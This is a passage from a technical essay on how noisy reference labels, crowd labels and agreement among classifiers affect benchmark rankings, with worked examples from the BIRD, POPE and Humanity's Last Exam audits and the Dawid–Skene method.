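Since B is larger than W, the order is safe whenever q_B is at least as high as q_W and both are above 50%. Dorner and Hardt assume this, and it is often reasonable. If the better classifier fails only on the hardest examples, then every example that only the worse classifier gets right is hard, and people mislabel hard examples more often. The assumption fails when the worse classifier has learned the labellers' mistakes, for instance because its developers trained it on part of the test set. Collecting more examples with the same kind of label then pushes the chance of picking the better classifier towards zero. Collecting several labels per example can help by bringing q_B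 and q_W closer together, though those labels could have been used for more examples.

Conditional independence can also fail without any copying, because some examples are harder than others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the term "instance-dependent" for label errors whose rate varies with the individual example and not just its category. If the label for an example is wrong with probability e, getting that example right is worth 1 − 2e of a point more, on average, than getting it wrong. If labels are wrong 5% of the time on easy examples and 35% of the time on hard ones, an easy example counts three times as much as a hard one, so a classifier whose advantage lies in the hard examples will look worse than it is. If a label is certain to be wrong, a correct answer scores one point less than an incorrect one.

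Reference labels and classifiers can also share errors when the labels come from a vote among the classifiers or from a related language model.

### Wrong labels in widely used benchmarks

The standard reference for label errors, a 2021 study by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, including 6% in the ImageNet validation set, according to *BigO(Bench)* (2025). Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of image classifiers on the full test sets. The ranking changed only when the researchers increased the share of mislabelled examples in the test set and scored the classifiers against the corrected labels. When that share rose by six percentage points, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. The researchers' explanation was that larger networks are better at reproducing systematic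 label errors from their training data, which raises their scores when the test labels contain the same errors.

Label errors of a few percent matter more when the leading systems are close. Each wrong label can change the gap between two systems by at most two examples, by marking one system's correct answer wrong and the other's wrong answer correct. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the gap could therefore shift by up to six percentage points. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this problem in the task of picking which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The best systems are within a percentage point of each other, so the few percent of expert annotations that are wrong can determine their order.

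In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba audited Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 difficult questions written by experts and widely used to compare language models. Outside specialists reviewed each question, the team compared the official answers with those of several language models, and its own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,832 revised or uncertain questions may have had correct answers, because the reviewers also counted faults in the worked solutions, which don't affect scores.

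After the corrections, the scores of seven models on the full set rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points. No model overtook another, although two that had tied now differed by 0.6 points. GPT-5.2 gained about two points more than Gemini 3 Pro, the leader. On the questions whose text or answer the team had revised, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The corrections may favour some models, because the team used model answers as evidence when deciding which questions were faulty.

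POPE tests whether models that interpret images report objects that aren't there. It is closer to the cases derived above because every question has a yes-or-no answer ("Is there a dog in the image?"). Its labels come from an older image collection. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 images, with two people agreeing on each label. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. They dropped another 13.8% and 4.3%, respectively, as ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

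Neuhaus and Hein then rescored 17 models on POPE's main metric, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Of the 136 pairs of models, 66 changed order, so the old and new rankings agreed hardly more than they would by chance (Kendall's tau = .03). Before the rescoring, only 4.4 points separated the first model from the last. Neuhaus and Hein note that the rankings on precision and on recall stayed roughly the same, so an evaluator who looked only at those could have missed the problem.

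InternVL2.5-26B also fell from third to tenth on balanced accuracy, although the ranking on that measure would have stayed the same if the label errors had depended only on the category. Part of the fall may come from dropping the ambiguous questions, but the model also shared some of the annotators' errors. On the version of POPE that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, it answered "yes" to 60 of the 1,500 questions labelled "no", or 4%. After the corrections its false positives rose to 111, so at least 51 came from the roughly 140 questions whose "yes" label was wrong. This means it made the annotators' mistake on at least 37% of those questions. For Ovis2-4B, which came first after the corrections, the minimum is 18%. The wrong labels typically involved a similar object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and the original scoring counted the same confusion by a model as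 correct.

### The BIRD audits

The highest error rates are in benchmarks for text-to-SQL systems, which turn a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The evaluator runs the system's query and the expert's "gold" query on the same database and counts the system as right if the results match. Unlike two wrong labels in binary classification, two wrong queries usually give different results. If the gold query is wrong, the evaluator therefore counts nearly every system as wrong, except one that makes the same mistake.

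BIRD, one of the most popular of these benchmarks, has 1,534 tasks in its development set, the part with public answers. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, had two doctoral students independently check each task in a random sample of 200, with two professors settling disagreements. They judged 68 gold answers (34%) wrong. Of those 68 errors, 47 remained in the revised version that the BIRD team published in November 2025 after its own expert review.

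To estimate the error rate for the whole revised set, Zhou and colleagues built an automatic checker. Four language models each write a query for every task. The software then checks whether their results match the gold query's, whether the queries have a similar structure, and whether the gold query fits the wording of the question. It learns how much weight to give each signal from patterns of agreement, without human labels. The checker flagged 571 tasks, or 37.2%. On the 200 hand-checked tasks, it caught 86% of the wrong answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct ones. The same correction used for imperfect human marking gives (.372 − .09) / (.86 − .09), or about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. For Spider, an older benchmark of the same kind, the estimate is 27%.

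Zhou and colleagues then estimated how large a lead on BIRD must be before label errors are unlikely to explain it. An error rate of 37% is about 564 tasks, and correcting one can move the gap between two systems by up to 2/1,534. If every correction moved the gap by that much in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total change would be 2√564 / 1,534, or 3.1 points. A lead would have to exceed 5.09 points for 95% confidence, and the top system did not lead any of the next 20 by that much. They call this estimate conservative, because most corrections would move the gap by less. But the calculation assumes that the corrections favour neither system on average, which is false if one system shares the annotators' habits.

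They also compared the development ranking of the top 30 systems with the official ranking on BIRD's hidden test set. Kendall's tau was .664, higher than the .41 their model of the label errors predicted for clean test labels. They suggest that the two sets may contain the same kinds of error, which would favour the same systems in both rankings. However, they deliberately made the model pessimistic about the development ranking, so its prediction may have been too low.

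In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random tasks from a text-to-SQL benchmark's development set, corrected the 48 they found faulty, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Systems moved five places on average, and Spearman's rho between the two rankings was .32. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (rho = .85), so the sample was not unusual.

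With only 16 systems, the 95% interval for rho is roughly −.2 to .7, but even .7 would mean that the ranking changed considerably. There were clear signs that systems and annotators made the same errors. On the tasks where the team corrected only the gold query, SFT CodeS-15B gained six points and lost three. In two of the three losses, it had left out the same keyword as the annotator, so both counted duplicates. Averaged across all systems, corrections turned 16.4 answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong.

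Besides fixing labels, the auditors rewrote ambiguous questions, corrected the background information supplied with them and, for six tasks, added data to the database. When they corrected only the queries by hand, the resulting ranking had a rho of just .59 with the fully corrected one. What counts as an error is also disputed. Jin and colleagues found faults in 52.8% of a 498-task subset of BIRD, counting ambiguous questions, while Zhou and colleagues cite other audits of BIRD's development data with error rates from 7% to 50%. So even after an expert audit, the ranking depends partly on what the auditors chose to repair.

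## Scoring classifiers against crowd labels

To score classifiers against crowd labels, the evaluator collects several labels per example, usually through an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, merges them into one reference label, and scores every classifier on the merged set. This approach is called "combine and score". The ranking will still be correct if the remaining label errors are independent of the classifiers and equally common throughout the set, so the merging method matters a great deal, as does the number of labels bought per example.

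### Majority vote

The simplest way to merge labels is to give each example the label that most workers chose, breaking ties at random. If each of three workers is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). If workers are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three votes, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. Odd numbers are best. Adding a fourth vote to three, for example, leaves accuracy the same, because it turns a correct majority into a tie as often as it turns a wrong one into a tie.

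Real crowds often fall short of this. In *SQUARE*, a benchmark for methods of merging labels, Sheshadri and Lease collected ten public datasets that have both crowd labels and gold labels. These are seven of them:

| Question put to the workers | Labels per example (average) | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Which sense does this word have here? | 10 | 99.6% |
| Which of these two events came first? | 10 | 93.9% |
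| Does the first statement imply the second? | 10 | 91.9% |
| Does this photo show a duck? | 39 | 75.9% |
| Is this tweet positive or negative? | 5 | 69.6% |
| Is this Mechanical Turk task spam? | 23 | 66.0% |
| Is this web page relevant to the search? | 6 | 64.8% |

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the gold labels. But the duck photos had 39 labels each, and the majority vote of 39 independent workers would be right about 90% of the time even if each worker were right only 60% of the time. Either those workers were barely better than chance, or many of them made the same mistakes on the same photos. Voting cannot fix shared mistakes, and in the extreme case that Dorner and Hardt describe, all workers get the same examples right and the same examples wrong, so the majority of a thousand votes is no more accurate than a single vote.

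Voting can even make labels worse when workers tend to make the same kind of error. Suppose each worker recognises only 40% of subtle rule violations and calls the rest harmless. A majority of five then recognises 32% of them, and a majority of eleven 25%. The merged labels have very few false positives but miss most violations, so they will favour classifiers that rarely flag anything, as with J and K in the previous section.

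Majority vote also counts a novice's label as much as an expert's. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) simulated two expert and three novice radiologists judging suspicious regions on mammograms. The experts recognised 90% and 80% of the cancers, and the novices between 55% and 60%. From those figures, the majority of the five would recognise about 83%, so an evaluator would do better to use only the best radiologist's labels, but in practice the evaluator doesn't know which radiologist is best.

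### The Dawid–Skene method

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate the workers' skills and the true labels together. Each is easy to estimate once the other is known, so the method starts from a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate each worker's skill, uses those skills to work out the most likely labels, and repeats the two steps.

With two categories, each worker j has two unknown rates, recall α_j and specificity β_j. The share p of examples that are positive is also unknown. For each example i, μ_i is the current probability that it is positive. The steps, in the version that Raykar and colleagues give, are:

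1. Set each μ_i to a starting value based on the votes.
2. Update the workers. Worker j's recall is the sum of μ_i over the examples that j labelled positive, divided by the sum of μ_i over all the examples that j labelled. Specificity is the same calculation with 1 − μ_i and negative labels. The new p is the average of all the μ_i.
3. Update the labels. For each example, let a_i be the probability of the observed votes if the example is positive, which is the product of α_j for each worker who voted positive and 1 − α_j for each who voted negative. Let b_i be the corresponding probability if it is negative. Then μ_i = a_i p / [a_i p + b_i(1 − p)].
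4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five workers label a large test set, half of it positive. Two of them are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, on positives and negatives alike, and their errors are independent. The evaluator sees only the labels, and starts by treating the majority's answers as true:

| | Estimated accuracy, two skilled workers | Estimated accuracy, other three | Probability that the skilled pair is right when the other three all disagree with it |
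|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | | | 0% |
| Round 1 | 85.6% | 68.1% | 78.5% |
| Round 2 | 88.0% | 62.2% | 92.3% |
| Round 3 | 89.4% | 60.6% | 95.2% |
| Final values | 90% | 60% | 96.0% |

Round 1 overrates the weak workers because their votes helped to choose the labels used to check them. The estimated gap in skill is still large enough to overturn the majority vote when the two skilled workers disagree with the other three. The final labels are correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for majority vote, which is less accurate than either skilled worker alone.

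Raykar and colleagues show that the result is a weighted vote, in which each worker's weight is ln[α_j/(1 − α_j)] + ln[β_j/(1 − β_j)]. The weight is 4.4 for the skilled workers and 0.8 for the weak ones, so three weak workers cannot outvote one skilled worker. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A worker who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their answers count as evidence for the opposite label.

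The evaluator can round each μ_i to a label and score the classifiers as usual, or use the probabilities directly, so that a flagged example with a μ_i of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false positive. Using the probabilities shrinks the gaps between classifiers slightly more than rounding does (to 80% of their true size in the example, against 85%). But it reduces random variation by even more, because doubtful examples hardly count, so the ranking is a little more reliable.

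On the mammograms, Raykar and colleagues' method separated true cancers from harmless regions with an AUC of .991, compared with .962 for the radiologists' vote shares. With one expert and seven novices, the figures were .967 and .872. However, the full method also learns from 27 measurements of each image region. In another run with five radiologists, the AUC was .972 with these measurements and .921 with the radiologists' answers alone. The simulated radiologists also behaved exactly as the method assumes. There is some evidence from real crowds, since the method needed fewer workers than majority vote to reach a given accuracy on the 800 pairs of statements in the table above.

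The method relies on three assumptions, and any of them can fail. Workers' labels must be conditionally independent given the true category. Raykar and colleagues admit that this isn't true in general, since almost every radiologist will recognise an advanced cancer. If several workers share a misconception, their agreement will look like skill and the method will give them more weight. Each worker's error rates must also be the same for all examples in a category. Finally, each worker must have labelled enough examples for the method to estimate two error rates. Among the 164 workers who labelled the pairs of statements, 94% of the possible worker–example combinations had no label. Sheshadri and Lease warn that complex models overfit such data, and describe a simpler alternative, ZenCrowd, that estimates one accuracy per worker.

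### One label on many examples, or several on a few

Merging methods make the most of several labels per example, but the money might be better spent on more examples. In the five-worker example, suppose the evaluator wants a ranking of two similar classifiers as reliable as 1,000 perfect labels would give. The rule from the previous section, that an error rate of e multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², gives these costs (the last row uses the equivalent calculation for probabilities):

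| Design | Examples needed | Labels to buy |
|---|---|---|
| One label each, from a random worker | 5,170 | 5,170 |
| Five labels each, majority vote | 1,760 | 8,800 |
| Five labels each, Dawid–Skene with rounded labels | 1,370 | 6,870 |
| Five labels each, Dawid–Skene with probabilities | 1,250 | 6,240 |

Collecting one label per example is the cheapest option, even though 28% of those labels are wrong. Dorner and Hardt prove that this holds generally when the alternative is majority vote. In their setting, an evaluator who can collect k labels draws k/m examples at random, gets m labels for each from randomly chosen workers, and takes the majority. The evaluator then picks the classifier with the higher accuracy on these majority labels. If each worker's label is right with a probability above 50% and k is large enough, m = 1 gives the best chance of picking the better of two classifiers.

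With a fixed number of labels, collecting one label per example ranks two classifiers more reliably than collecting several labels on fewer examples. Taking the majority of m labels per example multiplies the measured gap between the classifiers by (2M − 1)/(2q − 1), where q is the accuracy of one label and M that of the majority. But it leaves m times fewer examples, which makes the random variation roughly √m times larger. With three labels, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5, while the random variation grows by a factor of about √3, or 1.73. For the classifiers with accuracies of 82% and 80% from earlier sections, with labels that are 80% accurate and 3,000 labels in total, the weaker classifier comes out ahead about 12% of the time with one label on each of 3,000 examples, 18% with three labels on 1,000, and 22% with five on 600.

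The proof has to be more careful, because the usual inequalities only give upper limits on the chance of an error, and a lower limit for one design doesn't show that it is better. Dorner and Hardt use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a rare event falls as the sample grows. Let x be the chance that a labelled example favours the better classifier, y the chance that it favours the worse one, and z the chance that it favours neither. With n examples, the chance of picking the wrong classifier shrinks roughly like

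(2√(xy) + z)ⁿ

Majority voting makes x and y more unequal, which lowers the number in brackets, while single labels raise the exponent from n to mn. Both designs are useless when labels are no better than coin flips. Dorner and Hardt show that the single-label design has the better rate whenever labels are more accurate than that, and that its advantage in this rate grows with label accuracy.

The same formula gives the number of classifiers a test set can compare reliably. Suppose the best classifier is 85% accurate, all its rivals are 75% accurate, labels are 75% accurate and the budget is 1,500 labels. With one label per example, the guaranteed chance of ranking the best classifier first stays at or above 95% with up to about 17 rivals. With three labels per example, the limit is about two rivals.

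Cramér's theorem only covers large samples, so Dorner and Hardt checked small ones by calculating exact probabilities for almost five billion combinations of sample size, labels per example and accuracy. One label per example was never worse than several, apart from differences of around 10⁻¹², which they attribute to rounding. They conjecture that this holds for every sample size.

The theorem also holds when label errors depend on which classifier is right, under two conditions. The first, from the previous section, is that labels are at least as accurate where only the better classifier is right as where only the worse one is. Voting is less effective when examples vary in difficulty, and the second condition is that the resulting loss of accuracy is not disproportionately larger where only the worse classifier is right. Single labels still did better than voting in two-thirds of the computed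 cases that broke the first condition.

Dorner and Hardt list other exceptions. Several labels per example are better if the evaluator needs an accurate score for one classifier, not just a ranking, or if examples are expensive. With labels that are 80% accurate, three per example become cheaper than one once an example costs about 1.7 times as much as a label. Their proof covers only two categories and a fixed number of labels per example, so a scheme that buys a third label only when the first two disagree might do better. They also recommend collecting several labels per example on a small pilot sample, to find unclear instructions before buying the rest.

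The theorem defines a correct label as the answer that most of the whole crowd would give, and this is its most important limit for comparisons with experts. If most workers would mislabel a certain kind of violation, collecting eleven labels per example instead of one will not correct the error.

Related evidence comes from machine translation, where people rate systems instead of supplying reference labels. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

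### When ten or more labels per example are better

Korn and Welty (2026), two Google researchers, give what looks like the opposite advice. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, they write that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their advice comes from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which studied how best to divide a fixed budget between examples and labels per example.

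Pandita and colleagues built a simulator from datasets in which several people had labelled each item. The datasets covered toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive language as judged by people from 21 countries (D3code), and tweets about jobs. The simulator generates human labels and the answers of two artificial models, one worse than the other by a set amount. The researchers used it to find the smallest total number of labels that gave a statistically significant difference between the models, and the number of labels per example that gave the clearest result at that total.

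They did this for several metrics. One was accuracy, meaning agreement with the most common human answer. Another was total variation, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 90% of the time, the total variation is 0.3, although the model and the majority agree. The results at one setting of the gap between the models were:

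| Dataset (categories) | Accuracy: best labels per example | Total labels | Total variation: best labels per example | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (2) | 1 | 2,500 | 120 | 1,000 |
| DICES (3) | 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 500 |
| D3code (2) | 2 | 2,500 | 140 | 1,000 |
| Job tweets, question 1 (5) | 1 | 250 | 40 | 250 |
| Job tweets, question 3 (12) | 100 | 500 | 240 | 250 |

The two groups mostly agree about accuracy, since one or two labels were best for it on four of the five datasets. The fifth dataset has 12 categories, a case the single-label theorem doesn't cover. In simulations with one category more common than the rest, the best number of labels for accuracy rose steadily with the number of categories, from 1 with two categories to 10 with five and 80 with 12. An evaluator with many categories should therefore be wary of buying only one label.

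The advice to use more than ten raters is for evaluators who care about the spread of opinion, since a single label can't show how divided people are on a comment. The spread matters when measuring how offensive the public finds something, but less when reproducing an expert ranking, because an expert label is normally a single answer.

Even for the spread of opinion, the case for many raters is less clear than the table suggests. With 120 labels per example and 1,000 labels in total, the test set contains about eight comments, and with 240 labels per example and 250 in total, it contains one tweet. Few evaluators would trust a toxicity ranking based on eight comments. On the toxic comments with 2,500 labels in total, Pandita and colleagues report that the better model won on total variation 86% of the time with one label per comment, 77% with ten and 87% with 250, so one label did almost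 as well as 250. On accuracy, it won 86% of the time with one label and 65% with ten. Both models answered several times per comment in these simulations, and taking the most common answer let the worse one catch up. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their conclusions on newly collected labels, which they say was beyond their budget.

Both analyses assume that labels on different examples are independent. In practice, one worker labels many examples, so a lenient worker can affect a large part of the test set. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Korn and Homan (2026) ran simulations that track each worker across examples, and they recommend that dataset creators seriously consider using more annotators per input. The single-label design is safest when the evaluator spreads the work over many people.

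### Stable rankings under changes of annotator

If many labels are available, another question is whether the ranking would survive a change of workers. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a method designed for this. They rank AI systems whose individual answers people have marked, which differs from scoring classifiers on shared reference labels, but the merging problem is the same. Their method fits a version of the Dawid–Skene model with several grades of correctness. It then gives each answer its expected credit:

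credit(i) = Σ γ_ic × v(c)

Here γ_ic is the estimated probability that answer i belongs to grade c, and v(c) is the value of that grade, for example 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. An answer with probabilities of .1, .3 and .6 for these grades gets a credit of .75, whereas ordinary Dawid–Skene would assign it the most probable grade, correct, and give it a credit of 1. A system's score is the average credit of its answers.

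Bonagiri and colleagues define a method's stability as the average tau-b between its ranking with all annotators and its ranking with a random subset. In simulations with three labels per answer, stability was .989 for expected credit and .985 for majority vote. With nine labels it was .992 and .987. They also report the tau between each method's ranking and the systems' true quality, which is known in the simulations. Expected credit had its largest advantage when 40% of annotators were adversarial, with a tau of .996 compared with .977 for majority vote. These differences are small, and majority vote is well above the 0.9 threshold in every case.

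For real datasets they report how much each system's rank varied as the annotators changed (lower is more stable):

| Dataset | What people judged | Systems | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers from language models | 6 | .259 | .223 | .197 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in chatbot conversations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | Factual accuracy of summaries | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
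| MSLR | Summaries of medical evidence | 6 | .503 | .503 | .587 |

Expected credit did best only on MT-Bench, where about seven people judged each answer and were unanimous only 17% of the time. Even there, all three methods ranked the six models in the same order when they used every annotator. The two ties are weak evidence because each of those datasets has only one pair of systems to order. MSLR has two annotators and 39 summaries, too little data to estimate either annotator's reliability, and expected credit was the least stable method there.

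A method can also be stable without agreeing with experts. If most annotators prefer long, confident answers, any two groups of annotators will probably produce similar rankings, but both may differ from the ranking of a specialist who checks the facts. Bonagiri and colleagues had no separate expert ranking for the real datasets, so their results there can't show which method agrees best with experts.

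### Crowd rankings compared with expert rankings

*Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, by Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, directly compared crowd and expert judgments of search results at the UK's National Archives. The study ran 48 popular queries on two search engines. About ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each list of top ten documents, as did one expert who had worked at the archives for six and a half years. The crowd's 45 hours cost $43, or about half a cent per label, while the expert's three hours cost $106.

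Both sets of judgments put engine A significantly ahead of engine B, but the crowd saw a much smaller difference. The scores below are precision at ten, the share of the top ten documents that are relevant:

| Judge | Engine A | Engine B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | .81 | .51 | .30 |
| Crowd | .77 | .63 | .14 |

The formula for imperfect marking in the previous section predicts this pattern. Workers would produce the crowd's scores if they accepted 86% of the documents the expert called relevant and 39% of those the expert rejected. Those rates would shrink every gap between engines to 47% of its size. A third engine five points better than A would then appear only about two points better, a difference that 48 queries would probably not detect.

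The crowd was less reliable on engine A, the better of the two engines. Clough and colleagues calculated, for each engine, how well the crowd's score for a query correlated with the expert's. On precision at ten, Pearson's r was .60 for engine B and .29 for engine A, and −.03 for engine A on queries that sought information rather than a particular page. The workers reported almost equal satisfaction with A and B (4.18 and 4.08 out of 5), while the expert gave them 3.90 and 2.60. Clough and colleagues conclude that the crowd was good enough to choose between these two engines, but might not be good enough to compare A with a better one.

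Clough and colleagues summarise a 2008 study by Peter Bailey and colleagues that found much the same with judges who were not subject experts. These judges' labels separated good search systems from bad ones but made it harder to tell the top systems apart. Another 2008 study that Clough and colleagues cite found that non-specialists judged more accurately when specialists described what the searcher wanted. Clough and colleagues gave their own workers such descriptions.

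The National Archives result is weak evidence about rankings in general because it covers only two engines and one expert. With two engines, a coin flip would have matched the expert's order half the time, although luck is an unlikely explanation because both differences were significant. A second expert might have disagreed with the first about many documents, as the TREC assessors did with each other. The workers' average score for a query tended to be further from the expert's when their individual scores varied more (r = .54), so an evaluator could use that variation to find the queries on which the crowd is least trustworthy.

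## Scoring classifiers against one another's outputs

An evaluator with no human labels can still use agreement among the classifiers as evidence. If most of them are fairly good, one that keeps disagreeing with the rest is probably worse than they are. Jung and Lease describe three simple ways to turn this idea into scores:

- In majority vote, the evaluator merges the classifiers' answers as if they were crowd labels, and scores every classifier against the resulting "pseudo-gold" labels. This is a combine-and-score method.
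- In round-robin scoring, the evaluator treats one classifier's answers as the reference labels and scores all the others against them, then does the same with the next classifier's answers, and so on. A classifier's final score is the average of its scores against the others.
- In random sampling, the evaluator builds a label set by picking a classifier at random for each example and copying its answer. The evaluator scores every classifier on this set, builds many more sets in the same way, and averages the scores. Jung and Lease use 1,000 sets.

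Round-robin and random sampling are both score-and-combine methods. Random sampling follows Voorhees's procedure for mixing the labels of three assessors, but uses classifiers instead of assessors.

### Why round-robin and sampling give the same order

When the metric is accuracy, scoring classifier i against the answers of classifier j gives the share of examples on which the two agree. Both score-and-combine methods therefore measure how often a classifier agrees with the others, and its round-robin score is its mean agreement with them.

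In random sampling with K classifiers, a classifier has a 1 in K chance on each example of meeting its own answer, which it always matches. The rest of the time it meets the answer of one of the others. So

expected sampling score = [1 + (K − 1) × round-robin score] / K

With ten classifiers, a round-robin score of 70% corresponds to a sampling score of 73%. The sampling score always rises with the round-robin score, so with enough samples the two methods rank the classifiers in the same order. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 label sets, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.05 percentage points. Jung and Lease count the larger number of label sets as an advantage of sampling because it reduces variance, but for accuracy the extra sets only remove noise that the sampling introduced. An evaluator can calculate mean agreement directly instead. The two rankings can still differ slightly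 in a study like theirs, which ties classifiers whose scores are not significantly different.

The same formula holds for precision because precision divides by the number of examples the classifier flagged, which is the same whichever labels the evaluator uses. It does not hold for recall or specificity, which divide by the number of positive or negative reference labels, and that number changes with the labeller. Round-robin gives each labeller equal weight, while sampling in effect pools all their labels.

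Suppose a cautious classifier flags 10 posts and a liberal one flags 100, with no overlap. Classifiers P and Q flag 50 posts each, so their recall against each other is the same. P catches all 10 of the cautious classifier's posts and 20 of the liberal one's, for an average recall of 60%. Q catches 2 and 40, for an average of 30%, so round-robin ranks P ahead. After pooling, P has caught 30 of the 110 posts and Q 42, so sampling ranks Q ahead. On Jung and Lease's validation data, sampling reproduced the expert ranking on recall much better than round-robin did.

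Sampling also gives less weight than majority vote to examples on which the classifiers disagree. If six of ten classifiers call a post unsafe, answering "unsafe" scores 0.6 points on average under sampling and answering "safe" scores 0.4. Under majority vote, the same answers score 1 and 0, as they would if all ten classifiers had agreed.

### Random labels in search evaluation

The idea of scoring systems against labels sampled from their own output came from search. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Soboroff recalls reading Voorhees's finding that different assessors produce much the same ranking of systems, and wondering what would happen if the relevance labels were random. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments* (2001), Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan tried this on the runs from five years of TREC. For each topic, they pooled the top 100 documents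 from every run, drew some at random, and treated only those as relevant. They scored every run by mean average precision, repeated the process 50 times and averaged the scores.

Their method used a little expert information, because the share of documents drawn for each topic followed the true share of relevant documents. Later researchers got similar results with a small fixed percentage, so this hardly matters. It matters more whether a document goes into the pool once, or once for every run that retrieved it. Kendall's tau with the official rankings was .37 to .49 when each document went in once and .42 to .57 when it went in once per run, according to figures reproduced in Carterette and Allan's *Research Methodology in Studies of Assessor Effort for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. These values are surprisingly high for random labels, but the mistakes were concentrated where they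 do the most harm. The method placed the very best runs among the worst, though it ordered the poor and middling runs fairly well.

Two years later, Aslam and Savell explained why in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*. They measured the similarity of two runs by the overlap between the documents they returned, as in the comparisons of assessors. They then ranked the runs by their average similarity to all the others, ignoring relevance. Tau with the official rankings was .40 to .58, about as good as the .39 to .52 they found for random labels. The scores from the two methods were closely correlated, with a Pearson's r of .92 to .98.

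Aslam and Savell concluded that blind methods rank systems by "popularity" instead of "performance". A document that many runs retrieved is more likely to be randomly labelled "relevant", so a run scores well by returning what the others return. The best and worst runs both score badly because they return documents that the others don't. For classifiers scored on accuracy, the algebra above shows an exact relationship instead of a strong correlation, since the sampling score depends only on mean agreement.

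### When popularity tracks accuracy

Popularity, meaning a classifier's mean agreement with the others, can still be a good guide to performance. Suppose that on a task with two categories, one classifier is 95% accurate and three are 60% accurate. If their errors are independent, two classifiers with accuracies a and b agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the examples. The best classifier agrees with each weak one on 59% of examples, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. The best classifier ranks first because its mean agreement is 59%, while each weak one's is (59 + 52 + 52)/3 ≈ 54%.

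Now suppose that the three weak classifiers are copies of one another. They agree with each other on every example, and their mean agreement rises to (.59 + 1 + 1)/3 = .86. The best classifier still has .59 and ranks last. Majority vote behaves in the same way:

| | Score of the 95% classifier | Score of each 60% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement, independent errors | 59% | 54% |
| Mean agreement, three copies | 59% | 86% |
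| Majority vote, independent errors | 78% | 71% |
| Majority vote, three copies | 59% | 100% |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, the majority labels are 77% accurate. A perfect classifier that did not vote would score 77% on them, slightly less than the 95%-accurate classifier, which scores 78% because its vote helped to choose the labels. Soboroff points out more generally that an evaluation cannot show that a system is better than the labels used to score it, because the system is marked wrong wherever it improves on them.

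For independent errors there is a simple condition for the correct order. Classifier i's lead over classifier k in mean agreement is

(a_i − a_k) × Σ(2a_j − 1) / (K − 1)

where the sum runs over all the other classifiers. The more accurate of the two comes out ahead whenever the others are, on average, better than coin flips. The lead can be small, though. In the example, a gap of 35 points in accuracy becomes a gap of less than five points in agreement.

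If error rates differ between positives and negatives, the same condition applies to each category separately. So if the other classifiers find fewer than half of the positive examples on average, a classifier that finds more of them will agree with the others less. This could easily happen with subtle rule violations, and a blind score would then penalise classifiers for finding the violations that the evaluator wants them to find.

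The order can also reverse when the weak classifiers share only some of their errors. If their errors are independent, any two of them are both wrong on 16% of examples. The best classifier drops to last place once that figure passes 19.5%. Classifiers trained on the same data, or built on the same language model, could well share that many extra mistakes.

Carterette and Allan showed the same effect with search runs from six years of TREC. They replaced the documents in every run with others of the same relevance, so that no run's true score changed. In one version they chose the replacements at random, which broke up any shared mistakes. The correlation between a run's true score and its average similarity to the other runs was between .85 and .97. In the other version they gave all runs the same replacements in the same order, so the runs shared their irrelevant documents as well as their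 relevant ones. The correlation fell to between −.05 and .61.

Blind ranking worked only because the unaltered runs were about twice as similar in how they ordered relevant documents as in how they ordered irrelevant ones. Carterette and Allan warn that other collections of systems may not have this property. The risk is greater for classifiers with two categories, because any two that are wrong about the same example must have given it the same label.

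### Where the best systems end up

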